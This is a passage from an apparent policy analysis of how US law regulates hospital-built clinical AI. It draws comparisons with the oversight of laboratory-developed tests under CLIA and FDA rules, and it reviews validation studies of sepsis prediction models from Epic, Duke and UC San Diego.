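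Kesselheim's proposal would need an act of Congress, because the FDA can't oversee software that the statute excludes unless it uses the order procedure or the software belongs in the highest-risk class. The disagreement is partly about whether doctors who can read the software's reasons will catch its mistakes often enough, as the exemption assumes. The ChatGPT-4 study that Gottlieb cited poses a problem for both sides. If the doctors had deferred heavily to the chatbot, their decisions should have improved significantly. The decisions didn't, which is evidence against strong automation bias, at least in that setting. But the result also suggests that doctors are not very good at telling when software is right, which the exemption relies on them to do.

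### Whether developers removed features

Gottlieb wrote that developers of record systems had limited their software to avoid FDA review, but he named no company or feature and gave no count. The claim deserves some weight because a former commissioner hears a good deal from companies, but it is testimony rather than data, and he invests in the sector.

It is also unclear which rule the developers were avoiding. Craven reported that Gottlieb blamed the 2022 guidance for limiting what software could do. In the article itself, the remark follows a sentence about Congress's criteria in the Cures Act and seems to refer to them. That reading fits the incentives, because the Act excludes electronic patient records only if the software does not interpret or analyze them for a medical purpose, which gave a record company a reason to keep its product passive from the start. If that reading is right,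 the 2026 revision would bring back only some of the missing features. Comparing record systems before and after January 2026 would help settle this.

There is even less evidence about hospitals, because Gottlieb was writing about vendors. If a vendor leaves out a feature, a hospital may even have a reason to build its own version.

### The transparency rule for record software

A separate federal rule addressed the reasons behind a model's output, whether or not the model was a device. The federal health IT office (ONC) runs a voluntary certification program for electronic health records. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs, and the software supports care at more than 96 percent of hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. ONC could therefore reach most of the market by adding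 a condition for certification.

It did so in a rule called HTI-1. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These "source attributes" covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks and publish information about how they did so. People in the field called the list a model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

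In December 2025 the office proposed dropping the model card as part of HTI-5, a broader cut to the certification program. It said the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Developers had been supplying the cards for less than a year, so the lack of evidence was not surprising.

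ONC finalized the rule on October 26, 2026, the same month as Gottlieb's proposal. Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC retreated from much of its plan. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 criteria, but the final rule removes 14. It still eliminates the model card and the risk management duty. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 28 and takes effect 60 days later, on December 27, with some parts following on January 1, 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The old requirements therefore remain formally in force in early December.

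These changes matter less for hospital-built models, because the duty covered only tools that record companies supplied as part of their certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explained. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists health systems among the "third parties" whose tools might run inside a record system. For those tools, the record company had to let selected users write and revise the source attributes. A hospital could fill in the card for its deterioration score or leave it blank. ONC also declined to require a notice when another party's information was missing, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*, so a doctor might not have known that a card was missing.

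Hospitals lose some information as buyers. A data team deciding whether to build a readmission score or use the one in its record system could consult the model card to see which patients the vendor's model was trained on. After HTI-5 takes effect, the team will have to ask the vendor, which may decline to answer.

The FDA still asks developers who want to use the decision-support exemption for much of the same information, including the training data, validation results and inputs. But a hospital decides for itself whether its model qualifies, and it does not have to send the FDA the explanation it gives its doctors.

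## Laboratory-developed tests as a precedent

Hospitals have long made laboratory-developed tests for their own patients. A single laboratory designs, makes and uses such a test instead of buying a kit from a manufacturer. Examples include some COVID-19 tests, genomic tests for cancer and most newborn screening tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. For decades the FDA said that these tests were medical devices but rarely enforced its rules for them. It tried to start enforcing them more widely in 2024 but lost in court in 2025. The laboratories have been subject to a dedicated federal law since 1988, but there is no such law for the data science teams that build readmission scores.

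### What CLIA checks, and what device law checks

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) regulate the laboratory rather than the test as a product. Any facility that examines material from the human body to help diagnose, prevent or treat disease needs a federal certificate, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers the program.

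A hospital laboratory that develops its own test for an anti-rejection drug in transplant patients' blood must evaluate the test before reporting any results. It must establish how accurate and precise the test is, the smallest amount it can detect, what interferes with it, and the range over which its results hold. A laboratory that buys an FDA-cleared kit only has to confirm that it can match the manufacturer's figures. A director, whose qualifications the regulations specify, is responsible for the laboratory. Technicians run control samples of known concentration on each day of testing and hold back patients' results if a control comes out wrong. They verify the calibration at least every six months, according to the College of American Pathologists (CAP, 2026), which inspects and accredits more than 8,300 laboratories.

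CLIA also requires proficiency testing. An outside organization sends the laboratory samples without disclosing what is in them, then grades the answers. For many common tests, it sends five samples three times a year, and the laboratory generally has to get at least four right. A laboratory that keeps failing can lose permission to run the test. Unusual tests often have no proficiency program, so the laboratory has to check its accuracy some other way twice a year. Inspectors visit about every two years.

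Under device law, the FDA evaluates the product, including whether a kit's result is useful for its stated medical purpose. It does not check whether the laboratory that buys the kit keeps the chemicals cold or trains its staff.

CLIA's biggest gap is clinical validity, which is how well a test result corresponds to the patient's disease or risk. A laboratory can measure a protein accurately even if the protein has nothing to do with the disease. The regulations don't explicitly require the laboratory to show that the two are related, and inspectors often don't see a new test until doctors are already using it.

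OvaSure, a blood test for ovarian cancer, shows how much this can matter. Yale researchers developed it, and the laboratory company LabCorp began offering it in 2008. It combined measurements of six blood proteins into one result. In the published study, it detected 95.3 percent of the cancers and correctly cleared 99.4 percent of the healthy women. The researchers reported that 99.3 percent of positive results would be right, but that is true only if about half of the women tested have cancer. In ordinary screening, the rate is closer to 1 in 2,500, or 40 in 100,000. The test would find 38 of those 40 women and wrongly flag about 600 others, so about 6 percent of positive results would be right. LabCorp offered the test to women at high risk, but even at ten times the ordinary rate, only 39 percent of positive results would be right, and a positive result might lead to surgery.

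The FDA objected, arguing in part that OvaSure was not a laboratory-developed test because Yale had designed it and LabCorp was running it. LabCorp withdrew the test within months. A hospital-built model could fail in the same way if its developers tested it on a sample with a far higher proportion of sick patients than the hospital's wards have.

### From enforcement discretion to the VALID Act

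The FDA held that the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 gave it authority over all diagnostic tests. It used enforcement discretion for laboratories' own tests because most were simple and the specialists who ran them worked close to the patient's doctor. That description became less accurate once national companies began testing samples from every state.

In 2006 the FDA proposed to regulate laboratory-developed tests that feed several measurements into an algorithm and report a score for the patient. It worried that a doctor could not work out or check the score without the developer's help. Congress used much the same idea ten years later in the exemption for decision-support software. The FDA never finished the 2006 policy, and after the 2016 election it shelved a broader plan from 2014. In August 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA could not require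 review of these tests without a formal rule, but it withdrew that announcement in November 2021. These changes could leave a laboratory unsure what the FDA required even if its test stayed the same, and a hospital with an AI model is in much the same position.

Members of both parties introduced versions of the VALID Act in 2020, 2021 and 2023 to settle the matter by statute. The bill would have taken diagnostic tests out of device law and put kits and laboratory-developed tests into one new category under the same rules. High-risk tests would have needed full premarket review, while low-risk tests would have needed none. Many existing tests could have stayed in use without review.

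For much of the middle ground, the bill offered technology certification:

1. A developer would apply for a certificate covering a family of tests that use the same technology, such as DNA sequencing of tumors.
2. It would submit full evidence for one representative test, along with the procedures it uses to design, validate and monitor every test in the family.
3. The FDA would judge whether the procedures were good enough to produce valid tests, using the representative test as proof that the developer could follow them.
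4. During the life of the certificate, the developer could add or change tests within the family without a separate application for each one. It would have to apply again to renew the certificate, and the FDA could withdraw it.

This part of the bill looked most useful for software, and Gottlieb called the VALID Act a "novel blueprint" for the field in *Congress must adopt a more modern policy scheme for advancing medical AI*. A hospital could submit its readmission score as the representative model, along with its methods for selecting records, testing predictions on held-out patients and watching for model drift. After certification, the hospital could build a score for missed appointments or long stays without going back to the FDA.

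The difficulty is deciding which models belong to one family. Tumor sequencing tests share their chemistry and much of their software, so a laboratory that reads one gene well has given some evidence that it can read another. Two hospital models can share an algorithm and a database and still have quite different weaknesses. For example, a model that predicts whether patients will return within 30 days can be trained on returns recorded by the hospital, though these records miss patients who went to another hospital. A model that detects serious infections as they develop may depend on someone's later judgment of when each infection began, and it will learn the errors in those judgments. A certificate for AI would probably have to define the family by the kind of outcome and the clinical use as well as by the technology.

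The FDA has tried something like this for software. In 2017, when Gottlieb was commissioner, it began a pilot with nine companies to test whether it could assess a developer's general quality and then do less review of each product. The agency ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new legislation to run such a program properly.

The VALID Act came closest to passing that year, when a Senate committee attached it to a bill renewing the FDA's user fees. Congress dropped it from that bill in September and from the year-end spending package in December. Academic medical centers were among its opponents, and many wanted an exemption for their own laboratories. Gottlieb's proposal may meet less resistance because it is specific to these centers, but they have sometimes preferred no FDA framework to a new one.

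### The 2024 rule and the court that struck it down

With no statute, the FDA issued a rule on May 6, 2024. It added only a few words to the regulations' definition of diagnostic products, saying that they are devices "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The agency also announced that it would phase out enforcement discretion over four years. Starting in May 2025, laboratories would have to report harm and keep complaint files. They would then have to register and list their tests, adopt a manufacturer's quality system, and finally submit tests for premarket review, beginning with the riskiest. The rule covered nearly 80,000 existing tests at almost 1,200 laboratories, and the FDA expected it to cost well over $1 billion a year.

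The FDA asked in its 2023 proposal whether academic medical centers should have their own policy. It decided instead to let a laboratory in a health system, academic or not, skip premarket review and most of the quality rules for a test that met an unmet need of patients in the same system. It reasoned that laboratory staff who can talk to the treating doctor are better placed to catch a misleading result.

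The condition was narrow, because a need counted as unmet only if no FDA-authorized test was available and suitable for the patient. A lower price or the prospect of better performance was not enough. If the same condition applied to AI, the exception would not cover a readmission score that a hospital built only to fit its own patients better than an authorized commercial one. (The European Union's rule for in-house devices also depends partly on whether an equivalent product is on the market.)

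Two laboratory groups, the American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology, sued. The consumer group Public Citizen and five cancer and patient organizations filed a brief supporting the FDA. On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas ruled that the FDA had no authority over laboratory-developed tests. He vacated the rule weeks before its first deadline, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The LDT Final Rule Bites the Dust*.

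Judge Jordan started from the statute's definition of a device, which lists instruments, machines, implants and similar "articles". He read these as physical products and considered a laboratory-developed test a service, in which trained professionals apply a method to a sample and report what they find. The FDA had argued that a laboratory combines chemicals, instruments and software into a system that is itself a device. Jordan accepted that the components could be devices, but not that using them in a procedure creates another one.

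Jordan also relied on CLIA. Congress had written this separate law for laboratory services in 1988 and assigned it to a different agency, which suggested that Congress did not think device law already covered those services. Jordan gave little weight to the FDA's long-standing claim that it did, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Loper Bright* in 2024 that judges must decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency's reading.

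The government did not appeal, and on September 19, 2025 the FDA formally restored the old wording of the regulation.

This decision helps hospitals that build AI models only a little. The argument that a device must be a physical article is weak for software, because the exclusions in the Cures Act would have been pointless if software could never be a device. The argument about services is more promising, because a hospital that runs a score on its own patients and acts on it is arguably providing a professional service, not making a product. But Judge Jordan could cite CLIA as the law Congress had intended for laboratories, and no comparable law covers a readmission score. A court that called the score a service would leave it with hardly any federal oversight, and might hesitate for that reason. Other district courts are also free to disagree with Jordan.

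### Evidence on the quality of the tests

The laboratories' best evidence comes from proficiency testing. The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP, 2026) cites a 2018 comparison in JAMA Oncology by Annette Kim and colleagues, who collected 6,897 results from laboratories that had tested proficiency samples for mutations in three cancer genes, BRAF, EGFR and KRAS. Doctors use these mutations to help choose drugs. Laboratory-developed and FDA-approved tests both gave acceptable results more than 97 percent of the time. More than 60 percent of the laboratories that used an approved kit said they had changed the procedure, for example to accept other types of sample, which makes the kit a laboratory-developed test under the FDA's rules. AMP also cites a 2019 study that found very high agreement between laboratories on cancer tests that sequence many genes.

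These results are reassuring, and the first study is large, but it covers three genes whose medical meaning drug companies had already established in clinical trials. The laboratories showed that they could measure a known marker as well as a commercial kit can, without having to show that the marker was worth measuring. Whether the marker was worth measuring was the problem with OvaSure, and it is the main question for a new AI model. Laboratories also usually know which samples are proficiency samples and may take extra care with them, even though CLIA forbids special treatment.

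The FDA's evidence consists largely of individual failures. In 2015 it published 20 case studies of tests that had harmed or might have harmed patients, including OvaSure. Some gave false alarms, some missed disease, and others measured things with no proven link to the illness. The Association for Molecular Pathology replied that FDA review would not have prevented many of the problems. Even if the FDA was right about all 20 cases, they can't show how common such failures are, because the agency chose them and nobody knows how many other tests were sound.

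The FDA got a better sample during the pandemic. Its officials reported in 2020 that 82 of the first 125 requests from laboratories for emergency authorization of COVID-19 tests, or nearly two-thirds, had problems in design or validation. These laboratories already had to meet CLIA's standards. But the developers were working in a great hurry, and many of the problems could be fixed. The authorization requirement also caused delays in February 2020, when university laboratories with working tests had to wait for permission while the government's own kits were failing.

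A case at Duke University is closer to hospital-built AI. In 2006, researchers there published formulas that used gene activity in a tumor to predict which chemotherapy would work. Duke then used such formulas to guide treatment in three clinical trials. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, tried to reproduce the results. They found data shifted by one row and, for some drugs, reversed labels for sensitive and resistant cells. Duke suspended the trials in 2009, restarted them after a review it had commissioned, and ended them in 2010.

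The Duke case involved research, not routine testing, so it isn't evidence about laboratory-developed tests in general. But the mistakes were in the computation, so they could have occurred even if the laboratory had measured every gene correctly and passed every proficiency test. The case also casts doubt on the idea that academic centers can oversee themselves, since Duke had plenty of statisticians and its review still cleared the trials to resume. Outsiders found the errors because they could access the data, and few hospitals publish such data for their models.

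### The complaint about unequal rules

Manufacturers of test kits object that they and laboratories can offer doctors the same result under different rules. A manufacturer has to collect evidence, submit it to the FDA and wait, while a laboratory can validate its own version and start testing. In 2008, the biotechnology company Genentech petitioned the FDA to hold both to the same scientific standards when doctors use a test to choose a drug. Genentech had an interest in the outcome, because it sells cancer drugs that depend on such tests and belongs to Roche, one of the largest makers of diagnostic kits. The complaint still has some force, because fewer companies will pay for expensive trials that show whether a test helps patients if a competitor can skip them.

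Laboratories answer that they provide a medical service, not a product. They say that kits often do not cover the sample types and rare diseases their patients have, and that nobody would pay for FDA review of a test used 30 times a year. A flaw in a kit also affects every laboratory that buys it, while a laboratory's own mistake affects only its patients. This defense is fair for a hospital laboratory but poor for a company that receives samples from all over the country.

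The laboratory groups disagree about the FDA's role. AMP holds that federal oversight of these tests should come only from CLIA. The College of American Pathologists wanted the court to strike down the 2024 rule but accepted that the FDA has a role, according to Medtech Insight's *College of American Pathologists Supports FDA's Role In LDTs, Not Its Rule*. The American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA, 2024) sent the Senate suggestions for a new FDA framework for diagnostics in April 2024, shortly before it sued the FDA. Some of these groups therefore objected mainly to the FDA's use of device law without a new statute, which supports going to Congress first, as Gottlieb wants to do.

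Vendors of clinical AI could make the same complaint about hospitals that the kit manufacturers made. A company may need FDA clearance to sell a score that predicts patient deterioration, while a hospital uses its own score without ever having applied for clearance.

### Whether laboratory rules would fit an AI model

Some of CLIA's tools would transfer to AI fairly easily. Regulators could require a hospital to validate a model before use, document its limits and submit to inspection every two years. Proficiency testing, the laboratory director and the control sample are harder to copy.

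In a letter to the FDA, the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) proposed proficiency testing for AI. ADLM thinks this would help most with tools that adapt over time and tools for which tracking real patients' outcomes is too expensive. To test a model that reads tissue images, an organizer could collect slides on which a panel of pathologists agrees, send the images to 40 hospitals without the diagnoses, and grade the results they return.

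A readmission score is different because it has no correct answer that holds everywhere. The organizer could send out the records of 500 patients, knowing which of them came back. But whether they came back depended partly on the hospital that treated them, its follow-up clinics and how far away they lived. A model that another hospital had fitted well to its own patients might do badly on these 500, and a mediocre general model might do better. The test would still catch software errors, such as reading a missing value as zero. To judge the predictions, each hospital would need to check them against its own patients' outcomes, much as CLIA requires laboratories to check tests that have no proficiency program.

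Clinical AI also has no close equivalent of the laboratory director. CLIA specifies the director's training and makes the director responsible for every result. Doctors can take a board examination in clinical informatics, the use of information systems in medicine, but no federal rule requires a hospital to put someone with that qualification in charge of its models. CAP notes that the committees that choose AI tools for health systems may not include a pathologist, even when the tools are for the laboratory. A statute could fairly easily require a named director for AI, but training enough people for the job would take longer. The director would also need the authority to switch off a model even if a powerful department likes it.

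The analogy is weakest for control samples. A laboratory technician measures the same control each morning, so a change in the result shows that the instrument has changed. A hospital can do the same with a model by saving 100 old patient records and running them through the software every day. If the model gave a patient a 27 percent risk of readmission in January and still gives 27 percent in June, nobody has altered the software. But this check would not detect drift, in which patients like that one may now be returning 40 percent of the time while the model still predicts 27 percent.

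The model's inputs can also change when the laboratory follows the rules. ADLM points out that different devices often give different numbers for the same substance in the blood. Suppose the hospital buys a new analyzer that reads higher on a test for heart strain. The laboratory validates it, tells doctors the new normal range and complies fully with CLIA. For one patient, the higher number raises the sum z in the readmission score from −1 to −0.7. The predicted risk rises from 27 to 33 percent, crossing the 30 percent threshold, so a nurse phones the patient even though the patient's heart has not changed. The laboratory would need to know that the model exists to warn the data team.

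CAP argues that hospitals should monitor AI systems at least as often as conventional tests, which would mean at least every six months. This is practical for common outcomes. If a hospital discharges 1,800 patients in six months and readmits 270, it can estimate the share of readmissions the model predicted to within about 6 percentage points. If only 20 patients had the outcome, the margin is about 22 points, and a serious loss of accuracy could go unnoticed for years.

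Models that keep learning in use raise a further problem. A laboratory that modifies a test has to establish its performance again before reporting results. Applied literally, that rule would require a new validation after every model update, perhaps each week. CAP warns that an adaptive system can drift from the purpose for which the laboratory validated it, or disrupt other software connected to it. A hospital can avoid most of these problems by freezing the model and retraining it on a schedule, though it then loses some of the advantage of an adaptive system. Many hospitals would probably still choose to do this.

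### The 2026 consultation on CLIA

On July 16, 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked the public how to update the CLIA regulations, whose technical standards have changed little since 1992. The agencies asked how laboratories use AI to interpret results and how laboratories check that it works, including the quality of the monitors. They also asked about "data-only" facilities, which handle no specimens but analyze genetic data or images, or calculate risk scores that become part of a laboratory result. According to Epstein Becker Green, the general view is that such facilities do not need a CLIA certificate at present. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Tying Together* (2026) suggests that CMS might come to distinguish between a company that supplies software to a laboratory and one that performs part of the analysis itself.

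CMS had taken a firmer position earlier the same month, when it proposed moving software analyses of laboratory tests off the laboratory fee schedule, as Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* explains. CMS argued that the laboratory's work ends when it reports a result, and that later calculations with the result fall outside CLIA. ADLM (2026) asked CMS to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the calculation cannot be separated from the test when the inputs are not standardized. For example, the color intensity of a stained tissue slide depends on the scanner and on how the laboratory processed the tissue, so someone has to match local images to the developer's training images.

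ADLM has a good scientific point, and its members would also benefit if the work stayed in laboratories. But the argument has no obvious limit. The readmission and deterioration scores also use blood results that vary from one analyzer to another. If that were enough to make a calculation part of a laboratory test, CLIA could extend to much of a hospital's predictive software, most of which laboratory directors have never seen.

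Replies to the consultation were due by September 14. ADLM (2026) recommended holding AI tools in the laboratory to the same validation, monitoring and professional standards as traditional tests. In *CLIA's future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026), CAP opposed rules written for particular technologies and said existing rules could accommodate AI as long as a pathologist oversees it. CAP added that a laboratory cannot properly validate a system if the vendor withholds essential information as proprietary. A hospital that adapts a company's language model still faces that problem, unlike one that builds its own model from scratch.

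CAP had gone further in a February letter to the health department, offering its accreditation and proficiency programs as a model for evaluating AI. It conceded that CLIA does not directly apply to other medical specialties and described FDA review and CLIA as complementary. CAP sells these programs, so it would benefit if the government adopted the idea. It also has decades of experience running them at thousands of laboratories, while few organizations have comparable experience testing AI.

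After persuading a court that the FDA had no power over its members' tests, AMP asked CMS to amend the CLIA regulations to require laboratories to establish clinical validity. This would address the gap that the FDA had complained about for years. But the standard might not be very demanding. AMP's list of 13 kinds of acceptable evidence included clinical trials but also case histories and peer-reviewed literature, and OvaSure had a peer-reviewed study supporting it. A rule for either laboratory tests or AI would need to specify how good the evidence must be and how closely the patients studied must resemble those who will get the result.

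Epstein Becker Green thinks formal rulemaking is possible, if not likely, within one to three years. CMS will not have the advice of CLIA's expert committee, CLIAC, which the health department dissolved in 2025. The committee had the role of AI on its agenda in April 2024, according to its *Summary Report* (2024). Congress may also act. The Enhancing CLIA Act of 2026, which Representative Neal Dunn released in June, includes provisions meant to keep the FDA from regulating digital pathology, according to Discoveries in Health Policy.

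For now, the law can treat two similar models in one hospital differently. ADLM maintains that software inside a laboratory-developed test is exempt from FDA oversight along with the test. If that is right, a model that the hospital's pathologists build to find cancer in tissue slides could be subject only to CLIA, which requires a laboratory director, inspections and twice-yearly checks. A model that its radiologists build to find cancer in chest X-rays would be a medical device under the FDA's rules, and CLIA would not apply to it.

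## Sepsis models built by a vendor and by hospitals

Gottlieb's framework would sort clinical AI models partly by who built them. Sepsis is a good test of whether who built a model predicts how well it works, because a large vendor, Epic Systems, and several academic medical centers have built models to warn of it. Epic's record software runs in more than half of US hospitals and health systems.

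Sepsis is an overwhelming immune reaction to an infection. It can damage tissue and make organs fail. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in the hospital, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a brief from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP. Doctors want to treat sepsis early, but its first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are also common in other conditions.

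### Why early warning is hard to measure

No single test can confirm sepsis, so researchers must choose a definition before counting cases. Many use Sepsis-3, a 2016 consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. Critics say it detects sepsis late, and Medicare still judges hospitals by an older definition based on signs of inflammation, according to *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, a study of Duke University's model. Duke wrote its own definition. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that, by that definition, more than 20 percent of adults admitted through Duke's emergency department develop sepsis. Studies elsewhere find 2 to 7 percent, though some also include patients who went home from the emergency department.

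The count can also depend on what doctors did, because researchers using old records look for a culture and a course of antibiotics to decide whether anyone suspected an infection. If nobody noticed or treated a patient's sepsis, the patient is not counted as a missed case. An alert can also lead a cautious doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose kidneys are failing for some other reason. The records then show sepsis, and the false alarm looks correct.

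Researchers usually summarize accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Because these models rescore each patient many times, the AUC depends on whether researchers evaluate the whole stay or each prediction. Evaluating each prediction is closer to what a nurse experiences at work. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reported both measures for the current version of Epic's model. The AUC was 0.86 per hospital stay but only 0.62 per prediction, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one.

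With so many choices, published results vary widely. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) notes that record-based alerts in emergency departments had caught from 10 to 100 percent of sepsis cases, and that between 5.8 and 54 percent of the alerts were right.

### Epic's first model at Michigan

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on. Much like the readmission score, the model was a weighted sum of facts from the patient's record. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used the scores the model had calculated every 15 minutes during 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to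 October 2019, excluding scores from after a clinician had intervened. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

At a score of 6 or higher, a cutoff within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18 percent of all patients and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. Those counts give a prevalence of 6.6 percent, a sensitivity (the share of sepsis patients flagged) of 33 percent, and a specificity (the share of other patients left alone) of 83 percent. For every 1,000 admissions:

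- 1,000 × 0.066 = 66 patients have sepsis, and 934 do not.
- 66 × 0.33 = 22 of the sepsis patients are flagged, and 44 are missed.
- 934 × 0.17 = 159 patients without sepsis are flagged as well.

The staff would have 181 flagged patients to check, and 22 of them, or 12 percent, would have sepsis. There would be many false alarms because patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it. If the specificity rose to 95 percent with no loss of sensitivity, the hospital would still have 47 false alarms and 22 correct ones.

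Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical setup without the tuning hospitals do before launch. Epic said a cutoff of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would use a higher one. The argument about cutoffs doesn't explain the AUC of 0.63, which covers every possible cutoff. A higher cutoff would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more than 44 patients.

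Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 sepsis patients who did not get antibiotics in time and might otherwise have gone unnoticed. That is a fair point, since alerts are meant to catch such patients. But the model flagged 6,971 patients in total, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find each of the 183.

Much of the dispute was about what the model should predict. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. In that article, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. The commentary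 *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) cites figures that fit this explanation. The model's accuracy was 87 percent in one analysis but fell to 53 percent, barely better than chance, when researchers used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies of the sepsis model, covering 922,754 patients or visits, and found an AUC of 0.65, consistent with the model's poor performance at Michigan. Epic's model for unplanned readmissions came much closer to the company's reported performance, with a pooled AUC of 0.70 against the reported 0.73. Epic built both models, so the difference may be partly due to the task. Hospital records show clearly whether a patient came back, but someone has to decide what counts as sepsis and when it began.

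Epic's model did worse in centers with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Many academic medical centers, including Michigan's, fit that description, so a community hospital may have had better results from the same software.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version replaced the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, and allowed each hospital to retune the model on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

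*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems after each had switched to the new version. The old version kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only the time before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

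To compare the sites, they found the cutoff at each one that would let the model catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. The table converts their results to counts per 1,000 encounters, with false alarms rounded to the nearest ten.

| Model and site | Cutoff | Patients with sepsis | Flagged | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 6 | 66 | 22 | 44 | 160 |
| Version 2, Michigan | 14 | 41 | 25 | 16 | 160 |
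| Version 2, Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
| Version 2, Emory | 37 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| Version 2, MetroHealth | 35 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

The two Michigan rows use different definitions of sepsis and different groups of patients, so they only roughly show how much the model improved. The differences among the four sites are easier to interpret. A hospital that copied Emory's cutoff of 37 could miss many of the patients Michigan finds with a cutoff of 14. The model did worst at Michigan and Oregon, where all the patients came from academic referral centers. Emory's figures include community hospitals, and MetroHealth is a safety net hospital in Cleveland.

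The Michigan result looks better than it was because the researchers left out patients who became septic before the model's score could be used. Epic advises against using a score in the first hour unless a blood count is back from the laboratory. This exclusion removed 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model flagged 60 percent of the rest in time, or only about 42 percent of all cases (0.6 × 0.7). Doctors probably recognize many of the patients who arrive already septic, so missing them may matter less than it seems.

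Wong and colleagues found that, when each prediction was counted separately, clinicians would have to investigate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

All four sites had retuned the model before they launched it, so the study can't show how much the retuning helped. Retuning also makes it harder to distinguish a vendor's model from a hospital's, because Epic designed the software but data from each hospital's patients determined the final settings. If Congress counted retuning as developing a model, a large share of Epic's U.S. customers might qualify as developers.

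### Models from Duke, San Diego and Johns Hopkins

Duke University Hospital built Sepsis Watch using data from 42,000 inpatient encounters. It predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours and updates the prediction every hour. Along with the model, the team designed a procedure for responding to its predictions, in which a nurse watches a screen listing the emergency department's patients and phones the doctor about those at high risk.

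*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke put the system into use. In a six-month pilot, about 14 patients a day met the definition of sepsis and another 7 were at high risk, according to a 2025 review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. The review says that treatment improved, but the figures it gives, such as 62 percent of patients getting antibiotics within three hours, are from before the launch and can't support that claim. The pilot showed that a hospital could run such a system reliably, but it didn't establish whether fewer patients died.

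The University of California San Diego's model, COMPOSER, predicts sepsis four hours ahead and gives no score when a patient's data are unlike any it was trained on. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,217 sepsis patients from before and after the model's launch in two of the university's emergency departments. After the launch, the share of patients who died in the hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17 percent in relative terms, and the share who received the full set of recommended treatments rose by 5 points.

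A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else changed. The period before the launch, from January 2021 to December 2022, included several waves of COVID-19, while the period after it lasted less than five months. The researchers adjusted for trends over time, which helps if they modeled those trends correctly. Both departments also belong to one health system with a strong research team behind the project.

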